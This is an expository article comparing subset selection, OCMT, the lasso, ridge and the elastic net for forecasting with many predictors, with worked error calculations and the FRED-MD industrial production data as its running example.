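# Forecasting with many predictors: sparse selection, regularisation and factor models compared

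## Why many predictors make forecasting hard

Economic forecasters usually want to predict one variable, such as next month's industrial output, and have many series that might help, including employment, orders, interest rates and house prices. For the United States, well over a hundred series appear every month, but the usable record covers only a few hundred months. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear equation, picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors in past data. It works well with a handful of predictors, but with a hundred it can forecast worse than a method that ignores them all. Economists began to work on this problem systematically in the late 1990s (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*), and they still disagree about which remedy suits economic data.

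### The forecasting equation and the running case

Most of this work starts from a linear equation:

yₜ₊ₕ = α + β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + βₖxₖₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

Here y is the variable to forecast, h is the number of months ahead, and x₁ to xₖ are the k candidate predictors. The last term, ε, is noise, the part of y that cannot be forecast from the predictors. The forecaster estimates the constant α and the k coefficients β from T past observations. Researchers usually standardise the predictors first, rescaling each to a variance of one, so that coefficients on series in different units, such as an interest rate and a count of new houses, are comparable.

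Researchers often test forecasting methods on the growth of US industrial production. Growth over h months, in per cent at an annual rate, is (1200/h) × ln(IPₜ₊ₕ/IPₜ), where IP is the production index. The predictors come from FRED-MD, a free database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis updates monthly. McCracken and Ng (2015) explain in *FRED-MD* that earlier researchers had mostly relied on a commercial source whose licence barred them from sharing the data, and that two people starting from the same raw series could end up with different datasets. The first version of FRED-MD held 134 series on output, jobs, housing, orders, credit, interest rates, prices and the stock market. Dropping four with gaps left 130 that ran from January 1960 to December 2014.

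*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) used this version to forecast monthly industrial production growth, with 130 predictors (k) and 659 months of data (T). The number of series has since changed because sources discontinue some of them. For example, the St. Louis Fed's change log records the removal of a money-supply measure in August 2021. The April 2026 file had 126 series and 807 months, according to macroforecast's *FRED-MD* page, a software guide to the database. That is about six months of data per predictor, compared with five in the earlier sample, so waiting for more data raises the ratio only slowly.

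### What least squares costs

Suppose that the linear equation is correct, that the predictors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and are independent from one observation to the next, and that the noise has variance v. A forecaster who knew the true coefficients would then have an expected squared forecast error of v. One who estimates them by least squares has a larger error, and the addition is exactly

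v × k/(T − k − 1)

as long as T exceeds k + 1. (The constant is left out here, which changes little.)

*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) derives the forecast error caused by estimating the coefficients. Let X be the table of past predictor values, with T rows and k columns, and let v be the noise variance. The estimated coefficients scatter around the true ones with covariance v(X′X)⁻¹. When they are applied to a new month's predictor values, which have covariance Σ, the expected squared error in the forecast is v times the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of Σ(X′X)⁻¹. For Gaussian predictors, the average of (X′X)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(T − k − 1), so Σ cancels and leaves a k-by-k identity matrix, whose trace is k. The expected squared error is therefore vk/(T − k − 1), which doesn't depend on the correlation among the predictors, even though correlation makes the individual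 coefficients much harder to estimate precisely.

With 200 observations, the formula gives the following.

| Predictors (k) | Estimation adds | Average squared error in the sample | Expected squared error on new data | Share of variance the predictors must explain to beat the zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05v | 0.95v | 1.05v | 5% |
| 50 | 0.34v | 0.75v | 1.34v | 25% |
| 100 | 1.01v | 0.50v | 2.01v | 50% |
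| 150 | 3.06v | 0.25v | 4.06v | 75% |
| 190 | 21v | 0.05v | 22v | 95% |

Forecast error rises slowly at first, then sharply as the number of predictors, k, approaches the number of observations, T. Meanwhile, the fit to past data keeps improving because each extra coefficient lets the equation fit a little more of the noise. With 190 predictors, the equation fits the sample almost perfectly, but its errors on new data are more than twenty times the noise.

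The last column compares least squares with the zero forecast, which ignores every candidate predictor. The zero forecast has no estimation error but misses whatever the predictors could have explained. Least squares forecasts better only if the predictors truly explain more than k/(T − 1) of the variance of y. For industrial production, with 130 predictors and 659 months, that threshold is about 20%, which is high for monthly growth and applies only once all 659 months are available. Giannone and colleagues began their forecasting exercise with data up to December 1969, which gave them 119 months for 130 predictors. Even ten years later, with 239 months, estimation adds 1.2v to the mean squared forecast error according to the formula.

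When a model has as many coefficients as observations, least squares reproduces every past value exactly. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2014), in *High Dimensional Methods*, use this case to explain why the estimates must be restricted in some way, since the in-sample R-squared is one but the forecasts are likely to be very poor. When there are more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly but imply different forecasts, and least squares gives no basis for choosing among them.

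Real predictors are not Gaussian, but other distributions can reduce the error that estimation adds to least squares forecasts only slightly. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when observations are independent, this error is at least v × k/(T − k + 1) for any distribution of the predictors. With 100 predictors and 200 observations, that minimum is 0.99v, compared with 1.01v in the table for Gaussian predictors. Heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values, can increase the error. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 100 observations on 50 predictors and found an error well above the Gaussian formula when the predictors had heavy tails. Monthly economic series have extreme values in every crisis. They also depend on their own past, which these results do not allow for, so the formula gives only a rough estimate for industrial production.

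### Bias, variance and the need for an assumption

The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over many samples. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Least squares has no bias when the equation is correct, so all of its error beyond the noise is variance. A forecast that is always zero has no variance, but its bias is the entire part of the outcome that the predictors could have explained.

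A compromise between least squares and the zero forecast can do better than either. Suppose again that there are 100 predictors and 200 observations, and that the predictors truly explain half the variance of y, so that the signal and the noise have the same variance v. Least squares adds 1.01v to the mean squared forecast error, and the zero forecast adds 1.00v. Halving every least-squares coefficient, a crude form of shrinkage, adds only about 0.50v. Losing half of the signal adds a squared bias of 0.25v, but the variance falls to a quarter of its least-squares value, which is also about 0.25v.

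Halving the coefficients helps only if the signal is weak enough. If the signal had ten times the variance of the noise, halving them would add 2.75v, far more than plain least squares would. Mourtada shows that if T is at least k and nothing is known about the coefficients, no method can guarantee a lower worst-case error than least squares. If k is larger than T, every method's worst-case error is infinite. A remedy can therefore bring a large gain only when its assumptions roughly hold. For instance, Mourtada notes that ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients, is the best possible method if the true coefficients are drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

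When k is close to T or above it, forecasters have to make some assumption about the coefficients or the predictors. They can assume that most of the coefficients are zero, or that all of them are small. Or they can assume that the predictors move together because a few common forces drive them, and that y responds to those forces. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about which assumption is reasonable.

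### Sparse, approximately sparse and dense

Let s be the number of predictors with nonzero true coefficients. A forecasting equation is sparse if s is small relative to k and T. The forecaster does not need to know which predictors have nonzero coefficients.

Few economists believe that every other coefficient is exactly zero. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models*, call that assumption unrealistic and work with approximate sparsity instead. All predictors may matter, but a forecast using some set of s of them must come close to one using them all. Formally, the root mean square of the other predictors' contribution must be no more than K√(vs/T), where K is a constant. The term √(vs/T) is roughly the error from estimating s coefficients when the forecaster already knows which ones to estimate. Ignoring the remaining predictors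 therefore adds an error of at most K times this unavoidable estimation error. With T = 200, s = 5 and K = 1, the ignored part may have a variance of up to 0.025v. They also require s × log k to be small relative to T, since searching among more candidates adds estimation error. The bound on the ignored part describes what happens as samples grow, and K can be any fixed number, so no single dataset can strictly violate it.

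In a dense equation, most or all predictors matter a little. Suppose 130 independent predictors have equal coefficients and jointly explain half the variance of y. The best five-predictor equation would miss 96% of that explained variance, although no single omitted predictor would look important.

Whether an equation is sparse or dense depends on how the researcher writes the predictors down. Giannone and colleagues give the example of a variable that responds only to the first principal component, the weighted sum of the predictors that captures more of their joint variation than any other. The equation is sparse if that sum counts as one predictor and dense if the original series count separately. Like most of the literature on selection, they define sparsity by the original series, because a researcher can make any equation look sparse by recombining the predictors after the fact. The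 following sections use the same definition.

There are three main classes of method. Selection methods keep only a few of the original predictors, which suits problems that are sparse or approximately sparse. Penalised regressions, of which ridge regression and the lasso are the best known, start with all the predictors but penalise large coefficients. Factor models condense the predictors into a few common factors and forecast with those, which makes sense if the predictors move together and the factors contain most of the information useful for forecasting y.

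Authors define these classes differently, usually because of the lasso. Its penalty sets some coefficients exactly to zero and pulls the others towards zero, so it both selects predictors and shrinks coefficients. Giannone and colleagues class it as sparse, and ridge regression and factor models as dense. Chi and colleagues, who include Giannone, divide the field into principal components and shrinkage, and put both the lasso and ridge under shrinkage. A claim that "shrinkage" forecasts well may therefore not cover the lasso, depending on who makes it.

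### Judging a forecast

Because the fit to past data improves even as forecasts get worse, forecasters test their methods on data not used for estimation. In the industrial production case, Giannone and colleagues estimated each model on data from February 1960 to December 1969 and forecast the twelve months of 1970. They then added 1970 to the estimation sample, forecast 1971, and so on for 45 rounds. This expanding window keeps variance low by using all the data. A rolling window drops the oldest observations as it adds new ones, which keeps T fixed and lets the model adapt faster if the coefficients change over time. With either window, forecasters should choose settings such as penalty strength using only the estimation sample, so that the test data play no part in building the model.

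Agencies also revise their figures for months or years, so a test on today's data gives each method better information than a forecaster had at the time. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page has past versions of the monthly file going back to August 1999, which allow a stricter test.

The most common measure of accuracy is the mean squared forecast error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It means little without a benchmark. For industrial production, the usual benchmark is an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values; McCracken and Ng allowed up to six monthly lags. A method that cannot beat this autoregression has gained nothing useful from the other series. For variables whose past values barely help predict them, such as stock returns, the benchmark is often a forecast of zero or the historical average.

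Researchers report the comparison either as a ratio of the two mean squared errors or as an out-of-sample R-squared, which is one minus that ratio. When McCracken and Ng forecast industrial production one month ahead from 1990 on, a model with one factor had a mean squared error of 35.74, a typical miss of about six percentage points at an annual rate. Adding a second factor lowered the error to 35.39, an out-of-sample R-squared of 1% relative to the one-factor model. At twelve months ahead, the second factor raised the error from 9.22 to 11.20, an R-squared of about −21%. Adding a predictor to a least-squares equation can lower the out-of-sample R-squared, although it cannot lower the in-sample one. The out-of-sample R-squared is negative whenever a method's mean squared error is larger than its benchmark's.

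Small differences in accuracy between two methods may be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test measures whether the average gap between their squared errors is larger than chance would normally produce. The test needs care when one model adds predictors to the other, because the two forecasts become nearly identical if the extra predictors are useless. For such comparisons, McCracken and Ng used a different statistic, with critical values from simulation.

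All these measures assess only the point forecast. The log predictive score also assesses the uncertainty a model attaches to it. The model assigns a probability density to each possible outcome, and the score is the logarithm of the density at the outcome that occurred, averaged over the test period. A higher score is better. An inaccurate forecast lowers the score, and lowers it more if the model attached little uncertainty to it. In Giannone and colleagues' tests on six datasets, the models with better log scores mostly had lower mean squared errors too. The exception was a dataset on court rulings, where the dense model had a high log score because its predictive densities were wider when its point forecasts were less accurate.

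## Selecting a few predictors: the case for sparse models

A forecaster with too many predictors can drop most of them. Estimating the coefficients of only five predictors from 659 months of data adds less than 1% of the noise variance to the mean squared forecast error. Choosing the five from the same data adds more error, because some predictors fit the past well by luck. Selection methods differ in how they search for predictors and in how they guard against lucky fits.

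### Searching for the best few

Best subset selection dates from the 1960s at the latest. For each size m, the forecaster fits every set of m predictors by least squares and keeps the set with the smallest sum of squared errors. With 130 candidates, each of which can be included or left out, there are 2¹³⁰ possible equations, or about 1.4 × 10³⁹. Of these, 286 million have exactly five predictors.

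Finding the best subset of predictors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder showed in 2016 that modern optimisation software can handle many more than the 30 or 40 candidates that statisticians had long thought was the limit, because it rules out large groups of subsets without fitting each one. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried this with 500 observations and 100 candidates in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017). In one run, the software found the best set of eight predictors, out of about 186 billion possible sets, in three minutes, but most problems of that size took an hour or more.

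Forward stepwise selection is a shortcut. The forecaster starts with no predictors and at each step adds the one that most reduces the squared errors, given those already chosen. Reaching five predictors out of 130 takes 640 regressions. However, an early mistake stays in the equation. Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ + e, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and that a useless predictor x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three predictors have a variance of one. The covariance of y with x₁ or x₂ is 1, but with x₃ it is 1.2, because x₃ overlaps with both. Forward stepwise selection therefore tends to start with x₃, and more data makes this more certain. Best subset selection with m = 2 would find the right pair in a large enough sample.

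In simulations, Hastie and colleagues found that forward stepwise selection forecast about as well as best subset selection throughout, although the lasso beat both when the noise was heavy. With 100 candidate predictors, computing the best equations of up to 50 predictors took about two hours for best subset selection and less than a second for forward stepwise. Bertsimas and colleagues had found forward stepwise much less accurate, but they had used an information criterion to decide how many predictors it should keep. When Hastie and colleagues used separate validation data to make that decision for every method, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

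### Deciding how many to keep

Squared errors in the sample fall with every added predictor, so they can't determine m. Information criteria add a penalty for each one. The Akaike criterion (AIC) favours the equation with the lowest value of

T × ln(average squared error) + 2m

and the Schwarz criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with ln T, which is about 6.5 for 659 months. Adding a predictor lowers the first term by roughly the square of its t-statistic, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Under AIC, a predictor therefore earns its place if its t-statistic is larger than √2 in absolute value.

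That is a low bar for a search over many candidates. Chudik, Kapetanios and Pesaran (2018) proposed a method whose threshold rises with k, called one covariate at a time multiple testing (OCMT). Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, describe its steps. For each candidate in turn, the forecaster regresses y on a constant, any predictors that must be in the equation, such as past values of y, and that candidate alone. The candidate stays if the absolute value of its t-statistic exceeds

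Φ⁻¹(1 − p/(2k^δ))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, p is usually 5%, and δ is a constant between 1 and 1.5. The forecaster then tests the remaining candidates again, one at a time, alongside those already in the equation, and repeats this until none passes. The later rounds catch predictors whose effect another predictor had masked. Finally, least squares on the survivors gives the forecast.

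The table compares the thresholds for 130 candidates and 659 months. The last column assumes that all the candidates are useless and uncorrelated with one another.

| Rule | Threshold for the t-statistic | Useless predictors that pass, on average |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.41 | 20 |
| BIC | 2.55 | 1.4 |
| OCMT, δ = 1 | 3.55 | 0.05 |
| OCMT, δ = 1.5 | 4.15 | 0.004 |

Chudik and colleagues suggest the strictest setting when the omitted predictors depend on their own past, as monthly economic series do.

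OCMT is quick and avoids cross-validation, the practice of repeatedly holding out part of the sample to choose a setting such as m. Pesaran and Smith point out that the usual justification for cross-validation assumes independent observations and stable coefficients, which economic time series rarely have. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) reports that neither OCMT nor the lasso was better overall in Chudik and colleagues' own tests, but OCMT often made fewer false selections, with similar or lower forecast errors.

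### Why a few predictors may be enough

Belloni and colleagues illustrate the case for sparse models with the wages of prime-age white men in the 2000 US census, treating the census as the whole population to remove sampling noise. They approximated the average log wage at each level of schooling with five terms. A standard polynomial had a root mean squared error of 0.12. Five terms chosen by the lasso, with coefficients re-estimated by least squares, had an error of 0.04, because they let the slope change at 16, 17 and 19 years of schooling. The example shows that a good sparse approximation can exist where the conventional one is poor, but it does not show that a forecaster could find it in a small, noisy sample.

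Approximate sparsity involves a trade-off between the error from ignoring predictors and the error from estimating their coefficients. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, leaving one out adds its squared coefficient to the expected squared forecast error, while keeping it adds about v/T, where v is the noise variance and T is the number of observations. The ideal equation therefore keeps the predictors whose squared coefficients exceed v/T.

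Suppose that v = 1 and that the coefficients of 130 such predictors, ranked by size, are 0.5, 0.5/2, 0.5/3 and so on. All of them matter, and together they explain 29% of the variance of y. With 659 months of data, the ideal equation keeps the first 12. Omitting the other 118 adds 0.018 to the expected squared forecast error, and estimating the 12 coefficients adds about 0.018 more, for a total of 0.036. Least squares on all 130 would add 0.25.

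In practice, the forecaster doesn't know which 12 to keep. Searching for them raises the error from the order of s/T to the order of s × ln k/T, but the logarithm grows slowly. Going from 130 candidates to 1,300 raises ln k from 4.9 to 7.2, so the amount of data needed rises by less than half. This is the main statistical argument for selection when candidates are plentiful and observations are scarce. The argument depends on the coefficients falling off quickly from the largest, and fails if all 130 are similar in size.

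Sparse models also have practical advantages. A forecaster who relies on five series has only five to collect, clean and keep up to date. A central bank can also explain such a forecast to the public. Pesaran and Smith argue that machine-learning forecasts are difficult to explain, and that this is a major disadvantage when policymakers have to explain a policy persuasively. They add that small models tend to be hard to beat in forecasting competitions.

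### The bet on sparsity

In 2001, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman summed up the case for sparse models as the "bet on sparsity". They advised using a method that works in sparse problems, since "no procedure does well in dense problems", in the wording of a later book quoted in insideHPC's *Book Review* (2017). A forecaster who follows this advice gains if the truth is sparse and loses nothing if it is dense, because every other method would have failed too.

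Tibshirani later made the second half of the bet more precise, saying that if the truth is dense, no method can recover the underlying model without a large amount of data per coefficient. Andrew Gelman (2013) replied that in a dense problem nobody needs to recover the model. His point applies to forecasting, which requires only a good estimate of the weighted sum of the predictors, not of each weight.

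Estimating that sum can be easy. Giannone and colleagues note that if y depends on a few common factors, some combinations of the coefficients can be recovered even though the individual coefficients cannot. Suppose that each of 130 predictors is the sum of one common factor and its own independent noise, of equal variance, and that y responds only to the factor. The best forecast gives every predictor the same tiny coefficient, so the problem is fully dense. But a forecaster who averages the predictors has only one coefficient to estimate, and the average captures 99% of the factor's variance.

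Betting on sparsity is safer when the predictors share no factors. Shrinkage can still help, but in the earlier example, halving the coefficients reduced accuracy as much as missing half of the signal. The claim that dense problems are hopeless is therefore roughly right when the predictors are unrelated and data are scarce, but wrong when the predictors move together.

Gelman also doubts that many problems in social science are approximately sparse. In the problems he works on, coefficients vary continuously in size, without a clear divide between a few large ones and many tiny ones. He still finds sparse models useful because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and less sensitive to the details of the method.

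### A growth equation with one control

Belloni and colleagues used selection to test whether poor countries grow faster than rich ones that are otherwise similar, a long-standing question in economics. They had complete data on 62 candidate predictors for 90 countries, covering 1960 to 1985. By the formula for Gaussian predictors, least squares on all 62 would add 2.3v to the expected squared error on new data. Regressing growth on initial GDP per head alone gave a coefficient of 0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the answer depended on which other characteristics they controlled for.

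The square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso that needs no estimate of the noise variance, kept one control, the log of the black market premium. This premium is the gap between the official exchange rate and the street rate, and the paper interprets it as a measure of trade openness. With that control, the coefficient on initial GDP was negative, as convergence theory predicts, at −0.011 (90% confidence interval −0.022 to −0.001).

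Characteristics other than openness may also matter, because a control can add little to a forecast of growth and still be closely related to initial GDP. Leaving out such a control distorts the coefficient on initial GDP. Belloni and colleagues therefore also ran a selection step to find the controls that predict initial GDP, which they call double selection. This step picked six different controls: infant mortality, a measure of terms-of-trade shocks and four measures of education. The coefficient became −0.022, and adding the black market premium made it −0.030, almost three times the first estimate. The coefficient stayed negative, but its size depended heavily on the selection. Giannone and colleagues, who used the same growth data, found more support for equations with many predictors.

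### Finding the right predictors

A method can select exactly the right predictors only if their coefficients are well away from zero. For OCMT, Pesaran and Smith require coefficients much larger than √(s × ln k/T) when the noise has a variance of one, where s is the number of true predictors, k the number of candidates and T the number of observations. With five true predictors among 130 candidates, that bound is 0.19 for 659 months and 0.45 for 119 months, the length of the first sample in the industrial production exercise.

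Correlation also has to be limited, although methods differ in how much they tolerate. With two true predictors, the lasso meets its correlation condition if three absolute correlations sum to less than one: the correlation between the two, and the highest correlation each has with any useless candidate. The earlier example with x₃ fails this test, since 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 is 1.2. Nobody can check the condition on real data without knowing which predictors are true.

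OCMT does not need this condition, but it keeps useless predictors that are correlated with true ones. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026) proves that, with two true predictors and one useless predictor correlated with both, the probability that OCMT keeps all three predictors tends to one as the sample grows. Keeping the useless predictor is a selection error, but it does little harm to the forecast because an extra coefficient adds only about v/T to the squared error.

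### Leeb and Pötscher's warning

Some selection methods have the oracle property, meaning that in large samples they estimate the coefficients as accurately as if it were known in advance which ones are zero. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, argue that this property is misleading. It holds for any fixed set of coefficients as the sample grows, but at every sample size there are small non-zero coefficients that the method often misses. They prove that if a method reliably sets true zeros to zero in large samples, the ratio of its worst-case squared error to that of least squares grows without limit.

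BIC, for example, drops a coefficient right at its threshold about half the time. The squared error from dropping it is v × ln T/T, compared with an average of v/T for least squares. The ratio is 6.5 with 659 months and 9.2 with 10,000. Dropping one such coefficient still adds only 1% of v to the forecast error with 659 months. But if 130 uncorrelated predictors all had coefficients at the threshold, BIC would add roughly 0.7v, about three times as much as least squares on all of them.

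The usual tests and confidence intervals are also invalid if the researcher ignores the selection step, as Leeb and Pötscher (2005) warn in *Model Selection and Inference*. In a simulation with 100 observations and 200 candidate controls, Belloni and colleagues tested a true hypothesis about one coefficient at the 5% level. The test rejected it 88% of the time when they selected controls only for their ability to predict the outcome, but 5.4% of the time when they used double selection. They offer double selection as a partial answer to Pötscher's criticism and accept that no useful procedure is valid in every case.

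Selecting predictors also makes it harder to attach a margin of error to a forecast. In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, Leeb and Pötscher showed that even a large sample does not guarantee a reliable estimate of how coefficients, or predictions made from them, vary after selection. However, Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald (2014), in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, found that ordinary intervals came fairly close to their stated coverage for a more modest target, a quantity that depends on which model the researcher selected, instead of the true coefficient.

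### When the wrong predictor forecasts well

In *Challenges for Econometric Model Selection*, Bruce Hansen (2005) argues that researchers should treat models as approximations and judge them by how well they serve their purpose. If the purpose is forecasting, picking the wrong predictor may hardly matter.

Suppose y = 0.3x₁ + e, where the noise e has variance one, and a useless predictor x₂ has a correlation of 0.95 with x₁. Both predictors have variance one. The forecaster has 100 observations and keeps whichever predictor fits better. On average, the sample covariance of y with x₁ exceeds its covariance with x₂ by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The noise in that difference has standard deviation √(2 × 0.05/100), or 0.032, so the forecaster picks x₂ about 32% of the time.

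But x₂ captures 0.95², or 90%, of what x₁ explains. The part it misses has a variance of 0.09 × 0.0975, or 0.009. Using x₂ raises the expected squared error by less than 1%, from about 1.010 to 1.019. Averaged over all samples, including those in which the forecaster picks x₁, the increase is about 0.3%. Estimating coefficients on both predictors would give 1.021, slightly worse than using x₂ alone, and the zero forecast would give 1.09.

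| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Chance of picking x₂ | Loss from using x₂ | Average loss from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| 0.95 | 32% | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 42% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

As two predictors become more alike, selecting the wrong one becomes more likely but does less harm to the forecast. The selected predictor can therefore change from one sample to the next while the forecasts remain good. Unstable selection is a reason to distrust an economic interpretation of the chosen predictors, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are bad.

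This depends on the other predictors being close substitutes for x₁. If the alternatives were instead 129 useless predictors, unrelated to x₁ and to each other, one of them would fit better than x₁ about 40% of the time. Using that predictor would add about 0.18 to the squared error, twice what ignoring every predictor would add. The correlation also has to last. If x₁ and x₂ became unrelated after the forecaster chose x₂, the expected squared error would rise to about 1.18, also worse than the zero forecast.

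## Lasso and ridge: penalising the coefficients

A selection method either drops a predictor or keeps it at its full least-squares coefficient, whereas a penalised regression can keep it at a smaller one. Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge regression in 1970, and Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996. The elastic net combines the two. Each method chooses the coefficients that minimise the following:

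Ridge: sum of squared errors + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₖ²)

Lasso: sum of squared errors + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)

Elastic net: sum of squared errors + λ₁(|β₁| + … + |βₖ|) + λ₂(β₁² + … + βₖ²)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the estimates are the least squares ones, and as λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero. Forecasters leave the constant unpenalised. They also standardise the predictors first, because otherwise a predictor's penalty would depend on its units. They can exempt predictors that must stay in the equation, as Pesaran and Smith do in one version of their lasso.

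Ridge has an exact solution, (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y, where X is the table of past predictor values and I is the identity matrix. Adding λ to the diagonal of X′X makes it invertible, so ridge has a single solution even when there are more predictors than observations and least squares has infinitely many. The lasso has no such formula in general, but its objective is convex, so a computer can find the minimum without getting stuck at a local one that isn't the lowest. Belloni and colleagues present the lasso as a practical substitute for criteria such as BIC, which may require fitting every subset of the predictors.

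### Why the lasso produces exact zeros

Minimising squared errors plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising squared errors subject to a limit on the size of the coefficients. With two coefficients, the lasso's constraint |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ c is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one coefficient is zero. Ridge's constraint β₁² + β₂² ≤ c is a disc. In each case, the solution is the point where the smallest contour of equal squared error to reach the region touches it.

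Suppose the least-squares estimates are 3.0 and 0.4, and the predictors are uncorrelated, so the contours are circles around these estimates. Under the lasso constraint |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ 2, the nearest point on the diamond is the corner (2, 0). That corner would still be nearest for any second estimate between −1 and 1. The ridge constraint, a disc of radius 2, has no corners, and its nearest point is (1.98, 0.26). Ridge would set the second coefficient to zero only if its least-squares estimate were exactly zero.

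### Three coefficients under four rules

When the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, each coefficient can be estimated separately. With suitable scaling, the forecaster takes each least-squares estimate b and chooses the β that minimises ½(b − β)² plus a penalty. The table shows the results of applying several penalties of strength 1 to estimates of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4.

| Rule | Penalty on β | b = 3.0 | b = 1.2 | b = 0.4 |
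|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection, threshold 1 | ½ if β is not zero | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Lasso | absolute value of β | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ridge | ½β² | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Elastic net, equal mix | half of each of the two above | 1.67 | 0.47 | 0 |

The lasso subtracts the same amount from every estimate and stops at zero, while ridge multiplies every estimate by the same fraction. Raising the third coefficient from 0 to 0.1 lowers the squared-error term by 0.035. The lasso penalty rises by 0.1, which outweighs that reduction, so the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty rises by only 0.005, because the square of a small number is even smaller.

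The most accurate rule depends on the true coefficients. Abadie and Kasy (2017), in *The Risk of Machine Learning*, derive each rule's expected squared error for a given true coefficient. The next table shows the errors their formulas give when the penalties have strength 1 and the least-squares estimates are assumed to have Gaussian errors with variance 1. Least squares then has an expected squared error of 1 in every row.

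| True coefficient, in standard errors | Hard selection | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 4.25 |

Ridge works well when there are many small coefficients and no large ones, because its error grows with the square of the true coefficient. The lasso suits a mixture of many zeros and some moderate coefficients, and its error never exceeds 2 at this penalty. Hard selection suits cases where a few coefficients are large and the rest are zero. A threshold of 1 is too low to remove most of the noise, but raising it to 2 cuts the error for a true coefficient of zero to 0.26. However, the rule then drops a true coefficient of 2 half the time, which raises the error for that coefficient to 2.5.

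### Correlated predictors

The penalties also affect how correlated predictors split a shared effect. Suppose two identical predictors have a combined effect of 2. The lasso's penalty is 2λ whether one predictor gets the whole effect or each gets half. Ridge's penalty is 4λ if one gets everything and 2λ if each gets half, so ridge splits the effect equally. If the predictors are almost identical, chance variation in the sample determines which one the lasso keeps. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the elastic net, whose squared term pushes correlated predictors towards similar coefficients while its absolute-value term still removes some predictors.

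### Penalties as prior beliefs

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely different coefficient values are before the data are seen, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, set out the standard result that ridge and lasso estimates are posterior modes, the most probable values after the update. Ridge corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the lasso to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails. If both priors have a variance of one, the density at zero is 0.71 for the Laplace and 0.40 for the Gaussian, and a coefficient beyond ±3 is about five times as likely under the Laplace.

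For ridge, λ is the noise variance, v, divided by the prior variance of a coefficient. If 130 uncorrelated, standardised predictors jointly explain 20% of the variance of y, the signal variance is 0.25v. The squared coefficients then average 0.25v/130, so λ is 520. With 659 months of data, ridge multiplies each least-squares coefficient by 659/(659 + 520), or 0.56. If the predictors explained half the variance, λ would be 130 and the multiplier 0.84.

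The lasso estimate is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior. This mode can be exactly zero even though the prior gives no probability to a coefficient of exactly zero. The posterior mean, which minimises expected squared error, would almost never be zero. A lasso equation with five predictors therefore doesn't imply a belief that the other 125 are useless. A spike-and-slab prior can represent that belief directly because it gives positive probability to zero.

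### How accurate the lasso is

The lasso's accuracy depends on keeping out useless predictors. In a finite sample, every useless predictor has some chance correlation with the noise, and the largest of these correlations grows roughly like √(2 ln k/T). Chetverikov (2024), in *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics*, explains that the penalty should be just large enough to exceed the largest chance correlation, suitably scaled, with high probability. This penalty shrinks the coefficient on each of the s true predictors by an amount of order √(v ln k/T). Squaring and summing these reductions gives a squared forecast error of order v × s × ln k/T.

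This rate requires the equation to be sparse or approximately sparse. It also requires that no small group of predictors be nearly linearly dependent in the sample, because the lasso could not separate their effects. This second condition is weaker than the one needed to select exactly the right predictors. The basic theory also assumes a random sample, and monthly series don't meet that assumption.

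Unrelated slow-moving series can be highly correlated over a few hundred months, which makes near-dependence among the predictors more likely. *ARMAr-LASSO* (2024) deals with this by filtering each predictor with an ARMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past shocks. The lasso then uses the unpredicted parts. The paper tests the method on inflation forecasts from 309 monthly euro-area series.

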